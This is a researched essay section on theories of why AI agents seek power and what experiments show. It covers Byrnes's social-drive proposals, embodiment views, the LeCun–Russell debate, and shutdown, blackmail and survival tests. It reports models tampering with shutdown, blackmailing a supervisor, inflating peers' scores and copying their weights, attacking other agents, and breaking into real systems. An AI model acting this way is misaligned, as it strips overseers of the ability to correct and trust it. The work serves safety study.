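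A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* suggested that a language model could learn to pursue outcomes through reinforcement learning and still have human-like goals, because it first learned by imitating humans. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed box, building up new science. He thinks selection by results is the only workable way to decide which new ideas to keep, and that over the centuries it would dilute whatever the models had learned from human text. If he is right, imitation can't restrain such systems forever, but the thought experiment gives little indication of how long it would restrain the models that developers build next.

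He is more confident in his forecast for agents that get their abilities from reinforcement learning, which is how he expects AGI to arrive. They will have no Approval Reward unless programmers write it into the reward function, and nobody knows how to do that. He expects these agents to turn mild aims into extreme ones, so that "it's good if the human is happy" becomes a drive to make the human's happiness as likely as possible, by force and drugs if necessary. In a reply to a commenter, he pointed out that the only known ways to build a superhuman Go player produce programs that maximize in this way, such as AlphaZero. But AlphaZero has no information about anything beyond the board, so its single-minded play can't show whether a similar system would seek power in the world.

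Byrnes also considers ideal utility maximizers like those in Tarsney's theorems. He thinks Approval Reward does not fit the usual mathematics of such agents, at least not in a way that would produce its familiar effects in humans. An agent without Approval Reward would be ruthless only if nothing else restrained it, and its utility function may still give weight to other people's welfare, as Thorstad's does.

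### Giving AI social drives

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes imagines that a team has built a brain-like AGI, found it to be ruthless, and asked him what reward function to use instead. He would start with two human drives and leave out spite. The first, Sympathy Reward, makes people feel good when others seem to feel good. He thinks sympathy alone would become one more goal for a powerful AI to maximize, and the AI might strap everyone to a table and put them on a heroin drip. The second, Approval Reward, is supposed to counteract this, since it leads people to take pride in being honest and respecting what others want.

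Geoffrey Hinton made a better-known proposal of this kind in August 2025, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas. He said intelligent AI agents would soon acquire the goals of staying alive and gaining more control, and that trying to keep them submissive would not work. He suggested giving them maternal instincts instead, because a baby controlling its mother is the only case he knows of where a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He admitted he didn't know how to do this technically.

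Like Byrnes, Hinton assumes the incentive exists and looks for a way to restrain it. But a mother also overrules her child for the child's own good, and an AI system with feelings like hers might do the same to adults. Byrnes has a similar worry about sympathy without respect for what people want. He sees little use in adding love for humanity as a separate drive, because he thinks engineering it would be much the same as engineering sympathy and approval.

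Byrnes has serious doubts about his own approach. An AI system might extend its sympathy to teddy bears, or ignore humans as most humans ignore bacteria. Its sympathy might also outweigh its respect for norms, leading it to change the norms slowly until people accepted a life of drugged bliss. Byrnes thinks there should be a workable range between sympathy too weak to have any effect and sympathy so strong that it overrides everything else, but he doesn't know where that range is.

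An AI system that wants people's immediate approval will flatter them, and one that wants their eventual approval may brainwash them into giving it. Byrnes therefore hopes for a system whose pride grows out of its own tastes. A person who loves wine tends to admire other wine lovers, and so becomes proud of knowing about wine. Similarly, an AI system that hated being confused might come to take pride in working out the truth and telling people, whether or not they wanted to hear it. Byrnes would ask such a system to advise people on how to deal with superintelligence rather than act on its own. This is his favourite plan, though he writes that he hates it and expects it to fail.

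Byrnes is pessimistic partly because of a dilemma about when to stop training the system's feelings. If people keep correcting the feelings, the system will eventually reach situations in which the corrections reward the wrong thing. If people stop, the feelings may no longer mean what they once did as the system learns more about the world. Byrnes leans towards continuing, in part because people already live that way.

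### How well the account holds up

The brain circuit is a hypothesis. Byrnes called his specific proposals about social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best", and he commented on *Social drives 2* that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet identified the neurons that would mark someone as a friend or an enemy. A revised preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), still presents the theory as a sketch. Testing it in people would be hard because, according to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Understanding control instinctive behaviour*, the hypothalamus is too small for brain scanners to show clearly. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* praises Byrnes's broader picture of the brain, in which inborn rewards steer a general learning system. That picture could be right even if this circuit doesn't exist.

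Approval may also be the wrong explanation for some of the behaviour. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a theory that people have a distinct psychological system for learning norms, following them and punishing those who break them. A commenter on *Social drives 2* argued that approval can't explain how punishment began, because punishing someone wins approval only once people already see punishment as a sign of good values. Byrnes replied that punishment could have started with ordinary anger at people who get in one's way, though he had not worked out every step. For AI, the source of this restraint in people matters less than whether an artificial agent would have anything similar.

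In an earlier exchange with Byrnes, Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, argued that people are born with far fewer social instincts than Byrnes supposes. In his view, the main human drives are curiosity and empowerment, a general drive to gain influence over one's surroundings. He argued that any capable learner needs something like these drives, because the real world rarely provides rewards the way a video game does. On his account, people learn most social behaviour by combining them with a few inborn emotions, such as anger and empathy. For example, he sees status-seeking as the drive for empowerment applied to a group, and guilt as a form of regret that comes from empathy.

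Byrnes replied that people seek revenge because they crave it, not because they have worked out that it benefits them, and they sometimes seek it when it will ruin everything else they want. He added that social drives vary greatly between equally competent people, which suggests that intelligence doesn't require them. This is a good reply to the claim that any intelligent learner would develop human social motives, but Cannell's claim was narrower. Cannell agreed that an agent with only curiosity and empowerment would be unsafe, and that developers would have to add something like empathy, which he thought might be more fragile than the other drives.

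Their disagreement is therefore more about the cause of power-seeking than about its danger. If Cannell is right, power-seeking starts as a basic drive in any capable learner, so it can appear before the agent works out that power is useful. Developers would still need to supply a restraint, but a simpler one might be enough, because the system could learn the rest from living among people.

Even a real Approval Reward might fail to restrain a powerful agent, because an agent can change whose approval it seeks. One commenter on Byrnes's December 2025 essay described deliberately replacing the person whose approval they used to imagine with a fictional character of their own choosing. They had been extremely selfless, but they began to feel proud of acting in their own interest, and the deaths of people they loved barely affected them. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how an agent could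 keep the reward signal and lose the restraint. An AI system able to rewrite its own code might make this change much more easily.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith argues that an AI system's principles could be quite unlike a person's, as long as they led it to behave safely whenever it had a real opportunity to go rogue. He admits that this leaves some problems unsolved. For example, a system with long-term goals might find a harmful plan that its principles permit. If he is right, the absence of Approval Reward would explain why machines lack the usual human restraint, but developers might still be able to give them a different kind.

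## The view that it comes from missing felt experience

Some writers think the restraint that AI systems lack comes from a person's whole life rather than from one reward signal. People have bodies that can get hurt, they know what pain feels like, and they grew up among others who told them when to stop. An AI system has had no such life, which might be why it would pursue its goals without limit.

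This view has no single founding text, and the researchers closest to it were mostly trying to build better robots, not to explain instrumental convergence. *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* discusses both missing felt experience and instrumental convergence, but it doesn't claim that the first causes the second.

### Vulnerable bodies

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio start from homeostasis, the regulation by which a living body keeps itself within the limits it needs to survive. They think feelings are the mind's expression of how that regulation is going. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they propose that an intelligent machine should also have self-preservation as a goal of its own. They would build robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that a robot could detect a cut in its skin and start repairing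 it.

According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they thought such robots would not be dangerous, provided that the robots also had empathy. They suggested two rules for robots, to feel good and to feel empathy, and expected ethical behaviour to follow from "an obligatory link" between a robot's feelings and those of others. The restraint in this proposal comes from that link, because the body gives the robot a reason to look after only itself.

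Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), including Man and Damasio, make the stronger claim that preventing sociopathic robots requires AI that is both vulnerable and fully empathic. They criticize existing work on artificial empathy for concentrating on recognizing or displaying emotions rather than feeling them. A robot that only recognized or displayed emotions would be like Byrnes's uncaring observer in the ice-cream queue.

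*The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) tries to show how care could arise from vulnerability. An embodied agent is part of the world it acts on, so the world can damage its sensors, its limbs or its ability to choose. It is also mortal, because unless it keeps using energy it drifts towards states from which it can't return. To stay alive for long, it needs control over whatever its survival depends on.

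They measure this control as empowerment, roughly how much an agent's actions influence the future. In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach in a given number of steps. An agent that can reach eight states has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment, and a dead agent, which can only stay in one state, has 0. Christov-Moore and colleagues call the pursuit of this control "will-to-power," Nietzsche's phrase, and think any agent with homeostatic needs must have some of it to survive.

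The argument so far is that mortality produces power-seeking. The argument that it also produces care is more tentative. A mortal agent may come to care about others because they will outlive it, or because its own survival depends on theirs. But its dependence on people gives it a reason to keep them alive that lasts only while they are useful.

Christov-Moore and colleagues also predict that an agent with experience of irreversible damage will be cautious about drastic actions. That would be welcome if it made the agent reluctant to harm people, but for a mortal agent the most irreversible event is its own permanent shutdown. They acknowledge that such an agent "might resist shutdown or correction", but reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be even more dangerous.

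### Whether having needs makes an agent help

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested in simulation whether agents with bodily needs learn to help one another. They took the idea from capuchin monkeys, which share food through a mesh when only one of them can reach it.

In the simplest version, one agent (the possessor) has food and the other (the partner) does not. At each step, the possessor either eats or passes food to the partner. Each agent's energy is either high or low. When it is high, it has a 10% chance of dropping at each step, and once low, it stays low until the agent gets food. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

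The possessor earns reward when its need falls. Yoshida and Man set the need at about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.0 when it is low, so a hungry agent earns a reward of about 2.9 from a meal, before scaling. They compared four kinds of possessor. The first had only its own need. The second could also see the partner's energy level, which they call cognitive empathy. The third had half of the partner's need added to its own, which they call affective empathy. It therefore earned about 1.5 for feeding a hungry partner. The fourth had both kinds of empathy.

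Possessors with only their own needs rarely passed food, and seeing the partner's hunger didn't change this. Possessors that shared the partner's need learned to keep both agents fed. Those that couldn't see the partner's energy gave the partner more food than it needed, while those that could see it passed food mainly when the partner was hungry.

The results were similar in two larger environments. In one, the possessor had to carry food along a corridor. In the other, both agents moved around an open field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. Agents that didn't share each other's needs didn't learn to help even in the field, where each might need rescuing later.

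In a further experiment, the possessor could see only an outward "expression" of the partner's state, consisting of five numbers. It learned how its own expressions matched its own energy levels, then used this to estimate the partner's energy. The table shows the average number of steps both agents survived in the corridor over 20 trials.

| How the possessor used its estimate of the partner's energy | After learning to read expressions | Without learning to read them |
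|---|---|---|
| As information only | 342 | 295 |
| As part of its own need | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| As both | 2,812 | 1,182 |

In the corridor, an agent loses 0.003 units of energy per step, and the run ends if its energy falls to −1. A partner that started at the target level of 0 and got no food would last about 333 steps, so the possessors in the first row were apparently letting it starve. Possessors with an untrained, random way of reading expressions kept the partner alive longer than Yoshida and Man expected. The researchers have no firm explanation for this, and the results in that column varied widely between trials.

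These simulations count against the idea that vulnerability alone leads to care. Yoshida and Man (2024) had already concluded in an earlier version of the work, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, that helping requires some motive beyond an agent's own homeostasis. But this result comes partly from how they defined reward. The possessor earned reward only when its need fell, so a well-fed possessor lost nothing if the partner starved and the run ended, because any later meals would at best have made up for later hunger. If the possessor had lost reward when the partner died, it might have learned to feed the partner for selfish reasons.

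The remedy that worked was adding the partner's welfare to the possessor's reward function. This is much like the Sympathy Reward that Byrnes would give an AI system, and it doesn't obviously require a body. A programmer could reward an agent for reducing someone else's hunger even if the agent never got hungry itself.

Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite a simulation in which an agent tries to keep as many different futures open as it can. The agent gave up some of its own freedom so that a pet could move around more, although nobody had told it to care about the pet. But the designers had included the pet's states in the agent's picture of its situation, so the pet's movements added to the variety the agent was trying to increase.

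### Whether anything without a life would try to survive

If the drive to survive comes from being alive, a machine might not have one. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador took this position in "Don't Fear the Terminator" (*Scientific American*, 2019). They argued that animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, which AI systems never went through. They also argued that people associate intelligence with dominance because our primate ancestors used intelligence to gain dominance. In their view, intelligence by itself doesn't create a drive to dominate, "any more than horns do". They gave the example of orangutans, which are highly intelligent but live mostly alone, and whose females don't seek dominance.

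S. Abbas Raza had made a similar argument in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), that only a full process of Darwinian evolution could give a machine purposes of its own in the way that people have them. Amanda Gefter argues in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that stories of AI developing a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models. Her first example is a popular story in which GPT-4 hires a human to solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots, and lies about why it needs help. She calls the story "wildly misleading". The argument for instrumental convergence doesn't depend on machines having a will to survive, though people may well be too quick to see one in such stories.

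In an online exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Stuart Russell replied to LeCun by describing an agent whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch it off before it finishes, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of interference is 1%. Leaving the human alone is then worth 0.99 and pressing the button is worth 1, so the best policy is to press it. The agent needs no fear of death or desire for power to reach this result.

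LeCun answered that the robot's "self-preservation instinct" disappears once it has delivered the coffee. This effectively grants that a goal can give a machine a temporary reason to survive, without evolution. His main objection was that nobody competent would build a powerful machine with such a crude objective and no safeguards. The calculation partly supports him. If the agent also counted switching off a human as a loss of just 0.02, pressing the button would be worth 0.98 and the agent would leave the human alone.

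Zador doubted that attacking people would often be the best plan, since they might retaliate. Russell replied that it was the best plan in the case he had described, and that designers do give powerful systems the wrong objectives. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook no longer maximized clicks, and Russell asked why it had stopped, if not because clicks were the wrong objective.

Turner comments in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* that the participants should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, or that an agent will learn to seek power. Russell's example can't settle this question because it shows only that the incentive can exist without a survival instinct. LeCun and Zador's evolutionary argument doesn't settle it either, because evolution is only one way for an agent to get a reason to survive.

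The philosopher Maarten Boudry rejects instrumental convergence by name in *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, published by Human Progress. He thinks the argument assumes that a machine's goals will persist across every situation, as an animal's do. A chess program plays to win, but it doesn't resist being unplugged one move before checkmate. Boudry would give AI systems goals that apply only while they are running and that people can change at any time. He would also add a rule that any resistance to shutdown reduces the system's reward to zero.

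The chess program is weak evidence, because it has no information about its plug and no move that would protect it. The rule about resistance is also flawed, because an agent can lose nothing by resisting. Suppose finishing a job is worth 1 and being shut down first is worth 0. An agent that resists gets 0 if the rule takes effect and 1 if nobody notices. If the chance of getting caught is 90%, getting caught would have to be worth less than about −0.11 to make resistance a bad bet. A goal that applied only while the system was running would avoid this problem, much as Thornley hopes to do with preferential gaps. But developers train goals into AI systems rather than writing them in, so they can't simply choose a goal with this form.

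Boudry accepts that natural selection could produce machines that fight to survive. If AI systems copied themselves without human control, the ones hardest to remove would become more common, as happens with weeds, whether or not any of them planned to survive. He therefore suggests banning self-replicating AI. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he reports a warning from Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry that AI able to evolve could become dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence.

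### What bodily needs would add

LeCun's point about the coffee depends on the job ending. Once the coffee arrives, Russell's robot has no further reason to survive. A robot of the kind Man and Damasio propose would still need to keep itself in working order, because survival would be one of its final goals even if its owners gave it nothing to do.

A vulnerable body would therefore give an AI system a reason to resist shutdown beyond any that came from its tasks. Boudry would instead drop even Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot must protect its own existence, and build systems that don't mind when authorized people shut them down.

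But bodily needs might make an agent less greedy, because it can satisfy them. In Yoshida and Man's corridor, an agent's need is the square of the distance between its energy and the target of 0, and a meal adds 0.1 to its energy. If its energy is −0.3, a meal reduces its need from 0.09 to 0.04. If its energy is already 0, another meal raises its need from 0 to 0.01, so it does better to stop eating. An agent that wanted as much food as possible would not have this reason to stop.

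But an agent that plans ahead can be full today and still worry about being hungry tomorrow. It may store food, guard the store and try to control the supply. Christov-Moore and colleagues give the human example of saving money that might later pay for a necessary operation. Bostrom's agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips has the same problem. A limited need restrains an agent only if the agent also accepts a limited degree of safety.

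### Whether an agent has to feel suffering to care about it

Another version of the view is that an AI system without feelings might not understand suffering. Someone who has never had a migraine can learn what causes one, how long it lasts and what people will pay to stop it, and still not know what it is like. The system might know about all suffering only in this way. It could predict exactly when people would scream without understanding why that was a reason to stop, so their pain would not count against its plans.

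An agent can avoid causing pain without knowing what pain is like. A guide dog stops at the kerb without understanding traffic law, and developers could train an AI system to strongly avoid outcomes in which people suffer. A defender of the view can answer that trained habits may fail in unfamiliar situations, where someone who understood the reason for the habit would know what to do. This is the strongest form of the argument, and the agent that learned to run past the coin in CoinRun shows that the worry is reasonable. But in an unfamiliar situation, the system needs to recognize that people would suffer and to give that enough weight. It might learn to recognize suffering from human descriptions. Torturers know what pain is like, so having felt pain wouldn't guarantee that the system gave suffering enough weight.

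Some people find reason for optimism in this argument, saying that a sufficiently intelligent AI would be conscious, would therefore know what suffering is, and so would feel empathy. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* (If Anyone Builds It). They argue that human emotions serve useful functions, but that a mind can perform those functions in other ways.

Their main example is curiosity. People investigate odd things partly because they enjoy finding out, and this sometimes leads to discoveries nobody could have foreseen. A machine could instead estimate what the information is worth. Suppose digging up a discoloured patch of ground costs 1 and has a 1% chance of uncovering treasure worth 500. Digging is worth 0.01 × 500 − 1 = 4 on average, so the machine would dig even if it felt no enjoyment. It could also notice that odd discoveries have often proved useful,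 and set aside time to investigate things with no obvious value.

A machine without human feelings might not want to acquire them, for the same reason it might resist any other change to its goals. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. It could correctly predict that if it became capable of happiness, it would be glad of the change, but it would then make fewer cubes.

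This example assumes an agent that judges the future by its present goals, which Southan, Ward and Semler say rationality doesn't require. It also assumes that the agent starts without any human feelings or values. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that AI could have human-like values if designers knew how to instill them, and their argument is about minds that didn't begin with some seed of care. A language model might have acquired one from human writing, as Amodei's account of training suggests. So the argument works well against the claim that intelligence must bring empathy, but we can't use it to determine what a particular model has learned.

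Some writers go further and suggest that a machine without feelings would be harmless because it couldn't make decisions. An essay on Edge describes a patient called Elliott, who had lost the ability to feel that he wanted anything and struggled to choose his lunch or the colour of a pen. The essay concludes that we have nothing to fear from thinking machines unless they can also feel. If so, a lack of feeling would remove the disposition to seek power rather than a restraint on it. But Elliott's case is about how humans decide. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the chess program Stockfish chooses better moves than any human without being happy or sad about them.

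### Growing up among other people

Perhaps AI agents seek power because they lack an upbringing. Years of correction teach most children not to take things that belong to others. LeCun made this comparison in the debate with Russell, saying that people have always had to fix one another's values by teaching children how to behave and by passing laws. He meant this as reassurance, and did not say that AI would seek power because it had no childhood. He expected machines to be easier to control than children, because developers can change a machine's objective directly. He also proposed giving autonomous systems an objective with a trainable part, so that their handlers could teach them to behave.

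Another participant, Yuri Barzov, was less reassured. He pointed out that children spoiled by rewards can grow up to be criminals, and that developers also train AI systems with rewards.

Upbringing can teach restraint in more than one way. LeCun describes laws as creating an instrumental goal, "don't steal", which people adopt to avoid punishment. An agent that has learned only this will stop obeying when it is sure nobody can punish it, like Byrnes's robot that breaks the rules when its trainer looks away. A child may also come to care what its parents think, or to feel bad about hurting a friend, but on Byrnes's account that depends on inborn drives such as Approval Reward. A machine that went through the same childhood without those drives might learn what the rules were and who enforced them without coming to respect the rules.

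This version therefore doesn't explain why power is useful, and by itself it may not explain restraint either. It does suggest that what an agent learns will depend on whom it interacts with while learning. In 2025, the AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed that AI agents should learn mainly from their own experience, which could be very different from a human's, instead of from human data. Such an agent would have plenty of experience, but if it spent years running a warehouse, it might learn not to cheat suppliers only because those who find out stop delivering.

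Today's language models have had a kind of second-hand upbringing from reading about how people treat one another. Experiments by Tice and colleagues suggest that reading can teach a model some restraint without a body or a childhood, but OpenAI's later results leave it doubtful how much of that restraint carries over when the model acts as an agent.

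## What tests of AI agents show about the cause

An AI agent working through a list of maths problems gets a message warning of an imminent shutdown, tampers with the shutdown and carries on. It may have worked out that it can't finish the list if it is shut down. Training may have left it with a habit of staying on, whether or not that helps it finish the task. It may also be copying how machines behave in stories, or it may think its user cares more about the maths than about the shutdown.

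Researchers can tell these explanations apart by changing one feature of the test at a time. An agent that resists for the sake of its task should stop once the task is done, while one that resists out of habit should continue. If the agent is imitating stories, its behavior should change with how the scenario is written, even if it has nothing more to gain by resisting. If it misunderstood its instructions, clearer ones should end the resistance. Most tests so far have varied only one or two of these features.

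### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran the best-known test, which Thorstad reviews in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Thirteen models solved maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, they received a message that the next use of the command would shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

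Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think the shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He finds it more surprising that instructions didn't always help. When the user's message told models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown took priority over any other instruction brought its rate down to 2%.

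Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports a different result for Grok 4, whose resistance to shutdown rose from 93% to 97% under stricter instructions. The placement of the instructions may explain the difference. Palisade found more resistance when it put them in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than in the user's message.

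Researchers at Google DeepMind built a similar test to find out why models resist. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, reports 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro under each of five conditions.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems (no advance warning of a shutdown) | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and you must allow it | 84% |
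| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you after we wipe you | 100% |
| Shut down now that you have submitted your answers | 100% |

The 7% overstates how often the model resisted shutdown, because Google DeepMind counted anything except going straight on to the shutdown as a failure, even if the model only saved its work or submitted its answers early. The model also considered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33% of the failures without a warning and 89% of those with one.

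OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs under each of the last three conditions. If a model never fails in 500 runs, its true failure rate in that exact set-up is very probably below about 0.6%, or below about 0.3% if it never fails in 1,000. In a smaller replication for the training organisation BlueDot, o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions (Palisade itself reported 23%) and in none of 100 with instructions like Google DeepMind's.

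The last two rows of the table are strong evidence against a general drive to survive. Such a drive should have been strongest when the model faced replacement, and it should have lasted after the model submitted its answers. Palisade and Google DeepMind largely agree that the models were trying to finish the task rather than to survive.

The models might still have been reasoning instrumentally. Discussing Google DeepMind's results, one critic argued that the models had recognized that staying on would help them, but prioritized following an explicit instruction. On this view, a clear instruction outweighs the instrumental reasoning without removing it, and developers can't write an instruction against every harmful means an agent might find useful.

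A member of the team replied by distinguishing narrow from general instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model avoids shutdown because shutdown would stop its current task. In the general kind, training has made the model inclined to preserve itself whatever it is doing. He thought that instruction-following and the narrow kind fully explained the results. The critic answered that the theory requires only the narrow kind. In the critic's view, staying on is a convergent goal because the same simple reasoning applies to so many tasks, and a model that thinks harder will find more tasks to which it applies.

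The critic is right about the theory, since Russell's coffee robot also has no reason to survive once the coffee arrives. But the danger of this reasoning depends on how long the task lasts. The maths agent had a reason to stay on for a few more minutes, and Carlsmith's conditions for seeking power include having goals that cover a period long enough to gain power and use it. An agent running a company for five years would have the same reason to avoid shutdown throughout.

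Thorstad adds that Palisade studied a single task in which the models did no significant harm, and that the results for most of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown. He still thinks the results show that developers should make shutdown requests clear and explain them.

### Blackmail and the protection of other models

Unclear instructions explain less of the behavior in Anthropic's 2025 blackmail tests. In the version Thorstad describes, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. According to The Jerusalem Post, Claude Opus 4 turned to blackmail or similar misconduct in up to 96% of the scenarios tested, most often when it faced replacement or a conflict between its assigned goals. Models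 from other companies behaved similarly and often disobeyed explicit instructions.

The model could have sent the threat because it reasoned from a goal or because it was continuing a familiar story. The scenario included a secret, a deadline and a villain, which made blackmail a predictable next step, as it would be in a thriller. Anthropic favours the story explanation, mainly because of the experiments on training texts described under "The view that training produces it". Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that, according to the company, newer models no longer show the behaviour at all. This shows that training can remove the behaviour, but not which explanation is right, because training could remove either a copied habit or a conclusion the model reached by reasoning.

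Anthropic's later case studies cover other kinds of misconduct, such as altering records, hiding a change to code and mislabelling a transcript. In some, the model disobeyed its user's instructions in order to protect another model or influence an evaluation. Passing the original blackmail tests therefore doesn't show that developers have removed whatever caused the behaviour.

Two models may send the same blackmail email for different reasons, so studying a model's internal activity could help identify the cause. Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* describes how Anthropic's researchers did this with an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found a pattern of activity, which they labelled "desperation", that rose when the model was under pressure and made blackmail and cheating more likely. If so, calm calculation about how to reach a goal doesn't fully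 explain the behaviour, and the model may have learned from human writing how desperate people behave. But the pattern might also represent that the model is about to fail, which a system that only calculates how to reach its goal would need to track too.

The strongest behavioural evidence for imitation comes from models that protect one another. In a University of California study reported by Fortune (2026), models acted to keep other models running. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang lists ways models do this, including inflating another model's scores, tampering with the shutdown mechanism and copying the other model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) elsewhere. Yang notes that models often do this without any explicit incentive.

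The usual argument for self-preservation doesn't cover these cases, because an agent can usually finish its task after someone shuts down a different model. The University of California researchers suggested that models may have learned from human data how people protect loved ones and even strangers. They also suggested that models may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Both explanations fit the behaviour better than the rational-choice account does, but the researchers offered them as possibilities. Testing them would require models trained on different texts.

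### Agents with no task to finish

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) used a prompt that described the rules of a simulation but didn't tell the agents to survive or give them any other aim. They placed agents powered by eight models on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent used two units of energy to move and one to stay still, and died when it ran out. It could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy.

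In the harshest trials, two agents started side by side with 20 units each, and there was no food. Masumori and Ikegami ran these trials once with the ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that presented the situation as a game.

| Model | Attacked, ordinary prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared energy, ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
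| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |

Agents sometimes announced their attacks. In one trial, an agent reasoned that it had to act to preserve its existence, apologized to the other agent and then attacked. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on large amounts of text has given models rules of thumb that favour survival.

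The differences between models suggest that rational choice alone doesn't explain the attacks. Every agent faced the same prospect of starving, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, both capable models, never attacked. The game wording also changed what some models did without changing what they could gain, as we would expect if they were playing a role. But every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. GPT-4o therefore probably attacked in five of six trials with one prompt and one of six with the other. If the wording made no difference, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

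In another experiment, Masumori and Ikegami gave the agents the task of fetching treasure. GPT-4o obeyed every time when the route was safe. When the route led through lethal poison, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku each obeyed in a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time. Masumori and Ikegami describe the refusals as putting survival before the task. But an agent that cared only about the treasure might also have stayed out, because it couldn't bring any back if it died on the way.

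Not all the agents gathered resources without limit. In a larger simulation with plenty of energy, GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stopped moving around once they had enough energy and could no longer reproduce, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. If having more options were enough to motivate any agent, both should have kept exploring.

### How much a single instruction can change

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, also measured these tendencies with InstrumentalEval, the set of 76 written scenarios that Alparslan and colleagues used to follow a model through training. He gave the scenarios to several versions of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, and ended each prompt with one of two short passages. One urged the model to finish its objective without interruption and keep control of what it needed. The other required it to be open and to accept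 being overridden. A second model judged whether each reply proposed or endorsed behavior such as deception, avoiding shutdown or copying itself.

The larger version of Qwen3 trained to follow instructions gave such replies 82% of the time with the first passage and 3% of the time with the second. Versions trained only to predict text changed much less, from 60% to 25% in the larger size. Training a model to follow instructions therefore made its replies easier to shift in either direction.

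Hoscilowicz takes this as evidence against the idea that more capable models are harder to control. With the restraining passage, the larger instruction-trained model scored 2.8% and the smaller one 4.2%. Those percentages fit two and three replies out of 71, so they can't show much about the effect of size, and Hoscilowicz warns against reading anything into such small gaps. He compared only the two passages, so his results don't show what the models do without either one. The results also cover what models write about a scenario, which may differ from what they do with tools.

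An instruction can override a motive as well as create one, as the critic of Google DeepMind's conclusion pointed out. A hungry person may put down a sandwich when asked and still be hungry. So the large effect of a one-sentence instruction does not show that instrumental behaviour is only obedience.

The behaviour's consistency across scenarios may be more informative. Alparslan and colleagues found instrumental reasoning in 19 of the 76 scenarios before preference training. By the end of training, it remained in only six of those 19 and had appeared in three others. A settled drive for survival or resources should have shown up in more of the same scenarios. To check whether the model was just reacting to sinister language, the researchers also labelled each prompt for harmful wording, for whether it described a socially useful aim, and for whether it presented people as an obstacle. Together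 these features explained only about 15% of the variation in scores. Noise in the judging may account for some of the rest.

### Working around restrictions on real systems

In 2026, AI agents also took unauthorized actions outside simulations, mostly while trying to finish a task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' real systems during security exercises. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe.

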